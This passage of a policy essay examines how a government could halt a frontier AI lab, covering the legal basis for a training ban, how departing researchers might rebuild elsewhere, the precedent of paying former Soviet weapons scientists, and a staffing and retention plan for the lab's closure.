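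A ban on the work would also solve the problem posed by California law, because section 16600 protects only the freedom to practise a lawful profession. If Congress made it a crime to develop certain models, a contract not to develop them would no longer restrain anyone from lawful work. Even if section 16600 still applied, federal law would override it where the two conflicted.

### What a new statute would have to contain

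The statute should forbid an activity rather than single out one lab's former employees. The US Constitution bans bills of attainder, which are laws that punish named people or an identifiable group without a trial. In 1965 the Supreme Court relied on this ban to strike down a law that made it a crime for Communist Party members to hold trade union office. A law barring former OpenAI employees from training frontier models would invite the same challenge. Forbidding everyone to train such models without a licence would largely avoid it.

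The hardest part of drafting the law is defining the banned activity, because a criminal law has to be clear enough for people to know when they are breaking it. The amount of computing used to train a model is easy to measure, but any fixed limit would gradually become too high as better methods produce equally capable models with less computing. The statute could set a starting limit, let a regulator lower it after public notice, and separately forbid knowingly helping anyone to recreate the halted lab's models. Helping should include advice and management as well as writing code, since a chief scientist may write little code.

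Congress would also have to state that the law applies to Americans abroad, because courts otherwise presume that a statute applies only within the United States. The nuclear provision used against Ho is a good model. The law still could not bind a Canadian researcher who went home to Toronto and worked for a Canadian company. The custodian could pay her to agree not to do so, and stop paying if she broke the agreement, but only Canada could forbid the work. The statute should therefore authorise agreements with other governments before the halt begins, while the researchers are still in one place.

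The law should require the remaining labs to check what newly hired staff from the halted lab are working on, and give them legal protection for complying. It should also require a quick decision on job offers, because a researcher can't wait six months to learn whether a job is legal. The regulator might have 14 days to object, after which she could take the job unless she had hidden something. The prohibition should expire with the halt, and Congress should have to vote to renew both after a year or two. Otherwise the restriction could outlast any reason for it, as the conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac arguably have.

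### Liberty, compensation and free speech

The liberty objection to a ban is that a researcher who has broken no law would lose the occupation she trained 15 years for. She might think the government is wrong about the danger, and she might be right. American courts would probably not help her much, since for decades they have let legislatures restrict occupations for almost any rational reason. The better reply is the moral argument that governments already forbid private citizens to enrich uranium or keep smallpox, however skilled they are, and people accept this because the harm would fall on everyone else. That argument is convincing if the ban is narrow and applies to everyone. If the ban covers one lab while four others keep doing the same work, the government can hardly claim that the work is too dangerous for her.

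Congress could probably impose the ban without compensating the researcher, even though she would lose most of what she could earn. The Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property, but a person's future salary usually doesn't count as property in this sense. Even owners of physical property can lose such claims. When Kansas banned alcohol in the 1880s, a brewer named Peter Mugler argued that his brewery had become almost worthless, but the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing for stopping a harmful use of his property. Congress should still pay people whose work it forbids, at least for the first year, because a researcher who has lost her income has a strong reason to look for work in another country. Massachusetts applies part of this principle to ordinary non-competes. They can generally last no more than a year, and the employer must pay half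 the person's salary during that time or provide something else of agreed value.

Free speech is the objection most likely to succeed in court. Researchers publish papers and code, and American courts have treated code as speech. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published much of the same information. The government would probably have more trouble suppressing a paper on training methods.

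A ban on training models is easier to defend legally, since running ten thousand chips for a month is action rather than speech. Private advice falls between the two. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law against giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even on peaceful subjects, but stressed that people could still say what they liked independently. A halt law could similarly forbid a researcher to advise a project that is rebuilding the halted models. She would remain free to publish, give lectures and criticise the halt, though the people running the project could read what she published.

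## What departing researchers would need to rebuild

A common objection to halting an AI lab is that its researchers would simply leave and rebuild the work somewhere else. American law gives a custodian few ways to stop them from changing jobs, so the objection is a serious one. It has four premises:

1. Enough researchers leave together to form a working team.
2. Someone pays for the new project.
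3. The team obtains enough compute.
4. What the researchers carry in their heads is enough, without the old lab's weights, code and data.

The objection holds only if departing researchers can get all four, so a custodian could defeat it by blocking any one of them. But the four aren't independent, since a famous founder attracts both colleagues and investors, and the investors' money buys chips. Delaying the researchers would also have some value. If a rebuilt project took two years to catch up, the halt would have gained two years.

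### Enough researchers leave together

Small groups have left AI labs to start new ones many times. About a dozen people left OpenAI around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic, and they had trained a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022. Claude did not match OpenAI's best model until March 2024. Elon Musk's xAI caught up faster, with much more money and a data centre of 100,000 chips that it built in about four months.

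| Company | Who started it | Early money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2021) | About a dozen people from OpenAI | About $700 million by April 2022 | First model in about 18 months; level with the leaders in about three years |
| xAI (2023) | Musk and 11 researchers, several from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About $12 billion by the end of 2024 | Close to the leaders in about two years |
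| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Ilya Sutskever and two others | $7 billion by August 2026 | Nothing public after 29 months |
| Thinking Machines (2025) | Mira Murati and about 30 others, many from OpenAI | $2 billion before any product | First model in 17 months, weaker than the best |
| Mirendil (2026) | Two researchers from Anthropic | $1.2 billion within five months | Too new to judge |
| Discovery Loop (2026) | Jeff Dean and three others | $1.2 billion within about four months | Too new to judge |

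Each of these companies began with a few dozen people or fewer, while the largest labs employ thousands. If just 1% of the staff left a 3,000-person lab, they could form a team as large as Murati's.

Recruiting can also be very quick. Dean left his job as Google's chief scientist to found Discovery Loop in August 2026. Dean (2026) writes in *Our Seed Round* that the company received thousands of applications within 24 hours of its launch. Its staff held more than 400 interviews before they had an office, and the team had grown to 43 by December. A halt would make recruiting even easier by putting hundreds of experienced people on the job market in the same week.

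These examples probably make rebuilding look easier than it is, because groups that failed to raise money rarely make the news. New companies can also lose their founders. Thinking Machines lost one co-founder to Meta in 2025, and at least two more went back to OpenAI in January 2026. Daniel Gross, one of the three founders of Safe Superintelligence (SSI), left after a year and joined Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy the company.

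Researchers can also rebuild by joining an existing company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders of the start-up Inflection and most of its roughly 70 employees. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models, but didn't buy the company. That August, Google hired Character.AI's two founders and about 30 of its 130 staff in a similar deal, for a reported $2.7 billion. A team that moves this way has salaries and chips from the first day, as OpenAI's staff would have had at Microsoft in 2023.

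Britain's competition regulator decided it could review the Inflection hirings as a merger, and then cleared them. A halt law could use the same idea to require approval before any company hires more than, say, ten people from a halted lab within a year. That would slow a group moving together without stopping any one person from finding work.

### Someone pays

Investors have readily funded former lab staff. Thinking Machines raised its first $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, before it had released anything (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). Mirendil's founders left Anthropic after barely a year there and raised $200 million to sell AI that improves AI (Dina, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*, 2026). Five months later they raised another $1 billion (Rojas, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*, 2026).

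SSI has raised the most money with the least to show for it. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put its total funding at $7 billion. In July LinkedIn listed only 33 people as working there, according to *Ilya Wins a Big Bet from Jensen Huang* (2026) on the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. Globes wrote in August that a launch might be near, but by mid-November SSI had still released no model, product or paper, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026).

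SSI's founders promised from the start to release nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, so the lack of a release is not a failure. But it means that nobody outside the company and its backers knows how far SSI has got. A custodian would have the same problem with a rebuilt project that had rich investors and no need for customers.

Former employers sometimes fund the new companies too. Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested in Discovery Loop, and Google invested in Mirendil, whose chief executive had once helped lead a Google DeepMind team. They presumably preferred owning a share of the new company to opposing it.

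Investors expect to sell their shares one day, and after a halt, shares in a company doing the banned work would be hard to sell in the United States. Ordinary venture capital funds would probably stay away if the law also made it a crime to knowingly finance that work. But a foreign government's investment fund might see the halt as a rare chance to buy a first-class team.

### The team obtains enough compute

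A team with modest funding can now afford to train a good model. Thinking Machines' first one, Inkling, uses 41 billion parameters (another name for weights) for each token, a small piece of text, image or sound. The company trained it on 45 trillion tokens, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

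Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large training run. Ten thousand of them would therefore need about 32 days for the main training run, which would cost about $23 million at $3 per chip per hour. Experiments, failed attempts and reinforcement learning can easily cost many times more. The company itself also wrote that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today".

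Keeping up with the leading labs is far more expensive. Companies describe data centres on that scale by the power they draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion to build. At that price, a start-up could build about 2% of one with $1 billion. If it rented instead, and the owner had to recover $55 billion over five years, a gigawatt would cost at least $11 billion a year, so $1 billion would pay for about a month.

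The newer companies are trying to close this gap with Nvidia's help. In March Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced a plan to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, starting in early 2027. By September it was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports*. Nvidia (2026) also invested in SSI and said its chips would raise SSI's compute by an order of magnitude. But OpenAI (2025), an established lab, was planning on a larger scale in September 2025, when it announced a letter of intent, though not a contract, for at least ten gigawatts.

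A few companies control the supply of AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a handful of cloud companies own a large share of the chips already in use. Forkast argues that Nvidia's investments now let it determine which frontier labs survive and on what terms. That may be an exaggeration, since Google designs its own chips and rents them out, but a start-up without the support of Nvidia or a big cloud company would struggle.

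The government could use control of chips to hold back departing researchers whom employment law can't. A researcher can resign and move abroad without telling anyone her plans, but a hundred thousand chips need a building, a very large power connection and a supplier whom the government can fine. To stop a new company from rebuilding, the government would have to give orders to perhaps a dozen firms, which is much easier than watching several hundred people. It could, for example, make cloud companies ask any customer renting more than 5,000 chips how it plans to use them. Because the rule would apply to everyone, it would not raise the constitutional problem of singling out one lab's former staff.

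But chip controls mainly stop newcomers. They don't hold back a researcher who joins a rival lab, because she can use the chips it already has. Chinese labs already have large data centres and some chips made in China, and the Gulf states are building large sites with American chips. The US government can slow the growth of foreign compute, but it can't easily shut down what already exists.

Better methods would gradually weaken both chip controls and a legal limit on training compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and fewer than 4,000 in three.

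### What researchers carry in their heads

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that people have never written down and perhaps couldn't. Physics Today quotes them as saying that explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, and so stored and copied, while tacit knowledge can't be passed on entirely through documents or other impersonal means. A cook's recipe is explicit knowledge, but knowing by feel when dough is ready for the oven is tacit.

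MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used historical records and designers' recollections to argue that building nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. The Manhattan Project's physicists had expected the design to be the easy part. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in a summary for The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

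They concluded that if all design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them later would have to reinvent part of the work.

This argument supports a halt only if the experts grow old without teaching anyone. Researchers who leave a lab next month still have their skills. If tacit knowledge matters a great deal, locking up the lab's files does less to stop its former staff than to stop a stranger.

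Britain's atomic bomb project is a useful comparison. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, but Congress ended most of the cooperation in 1946, so they had to rely on their experience without full access to American work. The government decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952. The Soviet Union had detailed secrets from spies but almost nobody who had done the work before, and it tested a bomb in 1949. Both countries succeeded within a few years, and producing plutonium took up much of that time. This is another reason to think that a custodian should worry more about departing researchers' access to chips than about what they remember.

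Some evidence also suggests that tacit knowledge matters less than MacKenzie and Spinardi thought. As Nautilus describes, the Livermore laboratory in the 1960s asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design in about three years. But nobody built it, so the experiment did not test the practical skills that thousands of people had used at Los Alamos.

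AI research is more like designing a bomb than making one, because its product is software and a failed experiment uses up chip time instead of scarce plutonium. A team that has forgotten a technique can try twenty variations overnight, so it should recover lost skills sooner. Much of the field is also public. Dong's *Former OpenAI CTO's First Large AI Model* cites a Financial Times report that the design of Thinking Machines' model, Inkling, drew on DeepSeek-V3, a published Chinese model. Axios adds that the last phase of Inkling's training used data generated by another open Chinese model, Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines could therefore use other companies' work to replace some of what its staff had left behind at OpenAI.

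Some important knowledge is still private or tacit. Experienced researchers know which promising ideas failed, whether a result from a small model is likely to hold for a large one, and when an unusual fluctuation in a training run is a reason to stop it. They would take this knowledge with them, but each person has only part of it. A chief scientist may understand the whole plan but not know how the data team filtered the data.

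Murati's model Inkling is the best recent test of a rebuild that starts with experienced people and public methods. She had many former colleagues from OpenAI and $2 billion, yet after 17 months the result was some way behind the leaders. It's hard to say why, because the company also had less compute, lost several founders and was aiming for a model that customers could adapt. *Former OpenAI CTO Launches New Model* (Sun, 2026) reported that the company was already releasing a second-generation model, Inkling 2 Small, in November.

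The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only some months behind the strongest closed ones. Former staff could start from one of these, so losing their old lab's weights might set them back months rather than years. The premise about knowledge therefore looks largely true. The researchers probably couldn't match the halted lab quickly from memory alone, but they may be able to get close with an open model and a few good papers.

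### When AI does much of the research

In most of these cases, people wrote most of the code. Models now write most of the code at the leading labs and do a growing share of the research, so a departing team may need fewer people.

Dean writes that within days of Discovery Loop's launch, his team had built its own systems for storing files, tracking code changes and dividing work among its chips. It has since run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which AI agents try to improve the company's models and infrastructure. He claims that each person is at least ten times as productive as at other places the team has seen, which, if true, would let 43 people do the work of 430.

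Readers have good reason to discount the figure, because Dean was announcing a funding round and inviting applications, and he did not publish the measurements. He and his co-founder Sanjay Ghemawat also designed some of Google's most important computing systems, so few people could build new ones faster than they could, with or without AI. But even a threefold gain would let a group of 30 do what recently took 90.

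The labs report the same trend. OpenAI has an index that measures how much its models can contribute to building their successors. GPT-5.6 scored 16.2 points higher on it than the previous model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. OpenAI has since released several stronger models.

Forecasters have also changed their minds quickly. The AI Futures Project, a research group, forecasts when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that all its authors thought AI able to replace even the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They could be wrong by years, but a custodian should plan for the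 possibility that they are right.

If a model does most of the research, a thief who copies its weights has in effect taken most of the research staff, and can run as many copies as the available chips allow. The weights are then valuable for what the thief could build next with the model, as well as for what it can do today. A person of modest skill with the halted lab's best model might be more dangerous than the lab's ten best researchers without it.

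AI agents may also put some tacit knowledge in writing. A researcher who gives work to an agent has to write down what she wants, and the agent's logs record what it tried and why it stopped. Over a year, these records could form a detailed history of failed experiments, which a departing team would otherwise have to reconstruct from memory. A custodian should protect the logs almost as carefully as the weights.

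This changes which staff count as key. Engineers who mainly write code matter less to a rebuild, because a model can do much of that work anywhere, though they may still be essential for closing the lab safely. People who choose what the agents should try and can tell a real result from a lucky one matter more. So does anyone who can copy the weights or logs, including a storage technician who has never trained a model. A custodian with a limited budget for retention awards should start with these two groups.

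Compute also matters more when a team replaces people with AI agents, because agents run on chips. Ten researchers might soon do what 300 did, but only with a large data centre. AI therefore makes it easier to assemble a team but does much less to help it get chips, which strengthens the case for controlling compute.

Departing researchers could also rent a rival lab's model and have it do the work. The government could require American labs to refuse such customers, and the labs could watch for people using their agents to train large models. But a team could run an open-weight model on its own chips without needing a lab's permission.

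## Paying specialists to stay out of a field: the former Soviet weapons scientists

Limits on chips make it harder for departing researchers to rebuild a halted lab. A custodian could also pay those researchers to work on something else. The closest large precedent began in the 1990s, when Western governments and Japan paid tens of thousands of scientists in the former Soviet Union, many of whom had designed weapons, to work on civilian projects.

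### The fear after 1991

The Soviet Union left behind several hundred institutes that had developed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. An estimated 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists had worked there, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Many lost their jobs or much of their pay, and Western governments feared that they would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq, North Korea or terrorists.

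In February 1992 the US Secretary of State, James Baker, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, announced an International Science and Technology Center in Moscow to give former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). It opened two years later. In the meantime, some scientists were desperate. Igor Domaradskij, a former director at the Obolensk biological weapons institute, wrote in his memoir that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in March 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

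### How the grants worked

A team of scientists would propose a civilian project, such as a cancer drug or a way to clean up pollution. Their own government had to approve it and certify that the senior members had worked on weapons. If the United States might fund the project, American officials then checked its scientific merit and looked for military uses. They rejected a proposal for a rocket meant to launch several satellites at once, because it could also have launched several warheads. They also tried to fund only teams in which at least half the members were senior weapons scientists.

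The center paid the scientists through their personal bank accounts, which made it harder for their managers to take the money. GAO found that senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average worker earned about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine.

By the early 2010s the center had spent over $860 million on about 2,760 projects with some 74,000 participants, according to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013). That is about $11,600 per participant, including equipment and overheads. The center's first director, Schweitzer, counted more than 30,000 former weapons scientists among the participants in *The life and legacy of Moscow's science center* (2012).

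Most of these people did the work part-time. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects spent four and a half months or less on them, and some spent only a few days. The agreements did not let auditors ask what the scientists did for the rest of the year. Four biological institutes under Russia's defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so the program could not reach some of the people of greatest concern.

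A sister center opened in Ukraine, and the US Energy Department ran two similar programs. The Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which began in 1994, paid scientists and tried to find them permanent jobs with the help of American companies. The Nuclear Cities Initiative, which ran from 1998 to 2006, aimed to create civilian jobs in the closed cities where Russia built its nuclear weapons.

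Russia eventually decided it no longer needed the help. President Dmitry Medvedev ordered a withdrawal in August 2010, and the center closed its Moscow office in July 2015 and moved to Kazakhstan, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*. Schweitzer thinks the decisive problem was that no senior Russian official wanted to be responsible for the center. According to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center* (2026), the Trump administration ordered the United States to leave the Ukrainian center in January 2026, ending 30 years of American funding.

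### Did the money keep anyone from leaving?

The best-known evidence is a survey by Deborah Yarsike Ball, a security analyst at the Livermore laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber. Their paper, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), reports that a fifth of respondents would consider working in a "rogue" state. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a 2004 talk by Ball, reports that 12% of respondents who had received a Western grant would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea for work, compared with 25% of those who had not.

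A Russian firm interviewed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists for the survey between November 2002 and January 2003 (Gerber and Ball 2008, *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*). It interviewed extra grant recipients and applicants, then weighted the answers to correct for this. Only 7.4% of the scientists it contacted refused.

Still, the gap between 12% and 25% doesn't prove that the grants changed anyone's mind. Reviewers chose whom to fund, and the scientists they chose may have had better prospects at home anyway. Ball and Gerber's memo, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, gives some evidence against this explanation. It reports that Russian grants, which presumably also went to good scientists, did not make people less willing to work in these countries. But people who sought Western grants may have liked the West more to begin with.

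The scientists' answers may also differ from what they would actually do. The interviewers explained that they were evaluating Western aid, so a scientist hoping for another grant had a good reason to hide any interest in working in North Korea. And a scientist who said yes had only agreed to consider the idea, without having to weigh a real job offer or persuade a family.

The survey also under-represented two of the most important groups, nuclear weapons designers and scientists who had already left. Russia's nuclear ministry refused access to its institutes, and the interviewers had to replace 130 selected scientists who were working abroad or far away.

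The economist Ina Ganguli studied a different program, where she could better separate the effect of a grant from the quality of the person who got it. In 1993 the financier George Soros gave $500, about a year's pay, to each of more than 26,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union. They were basic researchers, not weapons designers. To qualify, they needed three papers in approved journals since 1988. A physicist whose first paper came out in 1988 could therefore get the money, while a colleague with an almost identical record but a first paper from 1987 could not. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) compared scientists on either side of this cutoff.

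She found that the $500 grants more than doubled the number of papers these scientists published and kept more of them in science, but the grants seem to have reduced emigration only in Moscow. Soros also gave $1,000 to the research teams of about 2,000 top scientists. This seems to have helped the team leaders emigrate, probably because it kept them productive enough to attract foreign employers.

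Ganguli's method gives much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the survey, but only for scientists near the line, who were not the top scientists. She also counted people as emigrants only if they published a paper with a foreign address, so her data would miss a scientist who went abroad to build missiles in secret.

GAO, the US government's auditor, checked whether the money reached weapons scientists at all. For *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), it examined the payment records of 97 Energy Department projects. Of the 6,453 people paid, 54% had not claimed any weapons experience, and they received 40% of the money. Of all those paid, 972 were born in 1970 or later and were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons.

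Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes that the auditors contacted said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. So a program meant to draw people away from weapons work was helping weapons institutes stay open. Staff at the Livermore laboratory replied that older scientists pass on what they know, so the younger ones are a risk too. That is a fair point, but the same reasoning would justify paying almost anyone at the institutes.

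The department also said it had helped create 2,790 long-term jobs, but it had not checked this. It counted 350 jobs at one institute, but officials could account for only 160, most of them part-time. The auditors did not choose the projects they reviewed at random, so the percentages may not hold for the whole program. An audit of payments also can't show whether the weapons scientists who were paid would otherwise have gone to Iran.

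According to *Swords into Market Shares* (2000), few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets by 2000, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories. The grants may be part of the reason, but so may patriotism, the Russian security services and scientists' reluctance to move to North Korea. Knowledge could also spread without anyone emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe foreign students studying at institutes in the former Soviet Union, including Iranians at a technical university in St Petersburg. The Russian government closed the Iranians' course in 1998.

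The grants probably reduced the temptation for some people, and they were cheap. But a program like this only lowers the risk, and one or two determined people can do a great deal of damage.

### How AI researchers differ

| | Soviet weapons scientists | Researchers at a halted AI lab | Effect on payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside pay | Very low | Very high | Much weaker |
| Legal employers | Few who wanted their skills | Many, including rival labs if the halt does not cover them | Depends on the halt |
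| Travel | Limits on people who knew secrets | Mostly free, and many are foreign citizens | Weaker |
| Belief in the work | Few wanted Iran to have a bomb | Some think advanced AI will do enormous good, others fear it | Varies by person |
| Large facilities | Needed to make material for a bomb | Needed to train a frontier model, but not to test many ideas | Stronger for training, weaker for ideas |

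Pay is the most obvious difference. At $22 a day for 250 days, a Soviet scientist cost $5,500 a year, so an AI researcher who earns $1 million costs as much as about 180 of them. The center could also offer five times the average Russian wage, which made it one of the best employers available to the scientists, but no government could be one of the best employers for leading AI researchers.

The government might not have to pay these researchers, because the custodian only needs them not to do the banned work. If an investment fund or a medical company hires a researcher to do something harmless, that keeps the researcher away from the banned work at no public cost. A bomb designer in a closed Russian city had few such offers. If the halt covers only one lab, though, the government would have to outbid that lab's rivals.

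A ban would also reduce how much specialists had to be paid to stay out of the field, because working in it would be less attractive. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminal penalties under an international agreement would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. If he is roughly right, the payments would matter mainly for the few people still willing to do the research despite the ban, who would probably include those who care least about money.

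The Soviet record is also less reassuring than it looks because the destinations differ. Ball and Gerber asked about Iran, Iraq, Syria and North Korea. Many thousands of Soviet scientists emigrated, often to the United States, Israel and Europe, and by 1999 Russia had only about half as many researchers as in Soviet times. The West had little reason to worry about most of those moves. A researcher from a halted American lab could move to London, Toronto or Singapore, and a custodian would have to worry about any such move unless the other country had joined the halt.

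Paying people to stop working on advanced AI would probably have the most effect on those without strong views either way about the work. Someone who thinks that it will cure most diseases may see the payment as a bribe, while someone who already thinks the work is too dangerous may need only enough to live on.

A weapons scientist could not enrich uranium at home, but an AI researcher can do some forbidden work with little equipment. Scher cites research which found that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A researcher with a grant for medical imaging could therefore test forbidden ideas in her spare time. Controls on compute would help at the next stage, because she would need far more chips to learn whether those ideas work at full scale.

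The custodian would be better placed than the Energy Department in two ways. Much of what an AI researcher knows, including the tacit part, may be out of date within a few years if others keep advancing, whereas a bomb design from 1985 still works. The custodian would also have the lab's own records of who wrote the training code, while the department had to take people's word for what they had worked on because the Russian government would not hand over their résumés.

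### What the proposals for a halt offer researchers

The most detailed recent proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and focus on stopping and monitoring researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of what Thinking Machines used for its first model, and would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

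They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Governments would check on them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. The main text of the proposal does not provide for these people's pay or future jobs. An earlier MIRI paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), suggests tracking where key researchers are and who they work for.

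Scher's 2026 paper does propose payments, but to whistleblowers. He suggests copying the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests that governments could offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A share of the penalties might be worth little if a secret project has no money left to seize, so a fixed reward would be safer.

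Monitoring researchers and paying them would work better together than either would alone. A researcher whom the government only monitors has a reason to avoid it, but a monthly payment gives her a reason to stay in touch, keep her address up to date and turn up for interviews.

### Grants, leave or public posts

The custodian should probably start with paid leave, because it is the quickest to arrange. Because Soros's foundation used a rule that anyone could check, it paid its grants within four months of announcing them. The Energy Department's elaborate reviews made scientists wait three months to a year for money they had already earned. In the first week, a custodian could offer leave to everyone who had worked on the lab's training code in the past year, provided they did no frontier research and reported any other work.

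Leave becomes less useful over time. Like garden leave, it only delays people, and ambitious researchers with nothing to do will get bored. After about six months the custodian should try to move them into other work.

Public posts in safety and oversight are the best option for those who qualify. They offer interesting work on advanced models and would give government testing bodies the frontier researchers they lack. Because the posts are full-time, the employer would also know what its staff do all day, unlike the Moscow center. But there might be only a few hundred such posts, and they would involve access to secrets, so they should go to researchers whom the government has good reason to trust.

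Grants for other research would suit many of the rest. The government should award these grants to individuals and spread the recipients among universities and companies. Funding a whole team from the halted lab would keep the team together and ready to restart, much as the Energy Department's money helped to keep weapons institutes open. Someone would also have to review the projects, because a better way to train a medical model may work for any model.

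All three kinds of payment need an end date. Schweitzer expected the Moscow center to last ten years, and it stayed in Russia for more than twenty. In 2007 the Energy Department was still paying for 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department thought no longer needed help. A custodian could review each researcher every year and stop paying once her knowledge was too old to be dangerous.

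## A worked staffing plan for halting one AI lab

Suppose the US government seizes a hypothetical AI lab with 5,000 employees and orders a custodian to halt its research. The lab's size is realistic. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). At least four in five had worked there for less than two years. At a lab that grew this fast, few employees would remember the older systems and backups.

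The custodian needs 150 people to close the lab safely. They work in 15 functions, such as storage, security and customer service. Each function has ten people and can manage with six. Another concern is the 400 people who know enough to help rebuild the research elsewhere. Fifty people belong to both groups, so the two groups contain 500 people in total, and the other 4,500 people at the lab are in neither. A real custodian would have to estimate these numbers and would probably get them wrong at first.

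### Why 90% retention is enough for closing but not for preventing a rebuild

Suppose each of the 150 closure staff has a 10% chance of leaving before the work is finished, whatever the others do. A function of ten then has about a 99.8% chance of keeping at least six people. The chance that all 15 functions keep enough is:

0.9984¹⁵ ≈ 0.976

So the custodian has about a 98% chance of never running short. If it does, it can often bring in a contractor or finish a few weeks late. The bigger danger is a function that depends on one person, which has a 10% chance of failing no matter how many people stay in other roles. Training a second person would cut that to 1%.

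The same retention rate is much less reassuring for the 400 people who could help rebuild. If 90% of them stay, 40 will leave, about as many as left Silicon Valley Bank for HSBC. Forty good researchers would be plenty to start a new lab, since Anthropic had only seven co-founders.

Suppose the 400 form 40 teams of ten, and each team has an independent 10% chance of leaving with backing. The chance that at least one leaves is:

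1 − 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.985

To bring this below 10%, the custodian would have to cut each team's chance from 10% to about 0.26%:

1 − 0.9^(1/40) ≈ 0.0026

No recorded retention scheme has come close to that. Closing the lab safely requires enough staff in each function to stay, but preventing a rebuild depends on the team most determined to leave.

The calculation overstates the risk if teams can leave but can't get chips. If limits on compute gave each departing team only a 1-in-40 chance of getting enough, the overall risk would fall to just below 10% even if four teams left. Limiting compute that tightly would also be hard, but it is more realistic than persuading 99.7% of teams to stay.

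However, the calculation also assumes that people leave as whole teams. Forty people who resigned separately could regroup later. To keep the chance of losing ten or more of the 400 below 10%, each person's chance of leaving could be no more than about 1.5%.

Departures also influence one another, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a famous former leader starts a new company. Each team has a 40% chance of leaving if the leader does so and a 2.5% chance otherwise. The average is still 10%, but the chance that at least one team leaves falls from 98.5% to about 71%. If the leader does start the company, however, about 16 teams, or 160 people, would be expected to leave.

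Such influence only harms safe closure. If the closure staff's chances of leaving varied in the same way, the chance that at least one function ran short of staff would rise from about 2% to about 20%. A first successful departure could also raise the average chance of leaving by showing everyone else that investors will pay. The custodian should therefore focus much of its effort on the few people whom others would follow and on the first group that tries to leave.

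### The timetable

| Time | Removed | Kept at work | Paid to stay away | Released | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | Nobody | Everyone | Nobody | Nobody | An outside auditor runs a rehearsal |
| First day | 10 leaders | 150 closure staff, from a draft list | Everyone else, on full pay at home | Nobody | 40 of the custodian's experts |
| First week | Anyone who disobeys | 150 closure staff | 350 researchers, including the 10 leaders | 4,500 others | The same experts, using interviews and logs |
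| Three months | Nobody | Nobody, once the closure passes inspection | 400 researchers | 100 closure staff | An outside engineer and the custodian's researchers |
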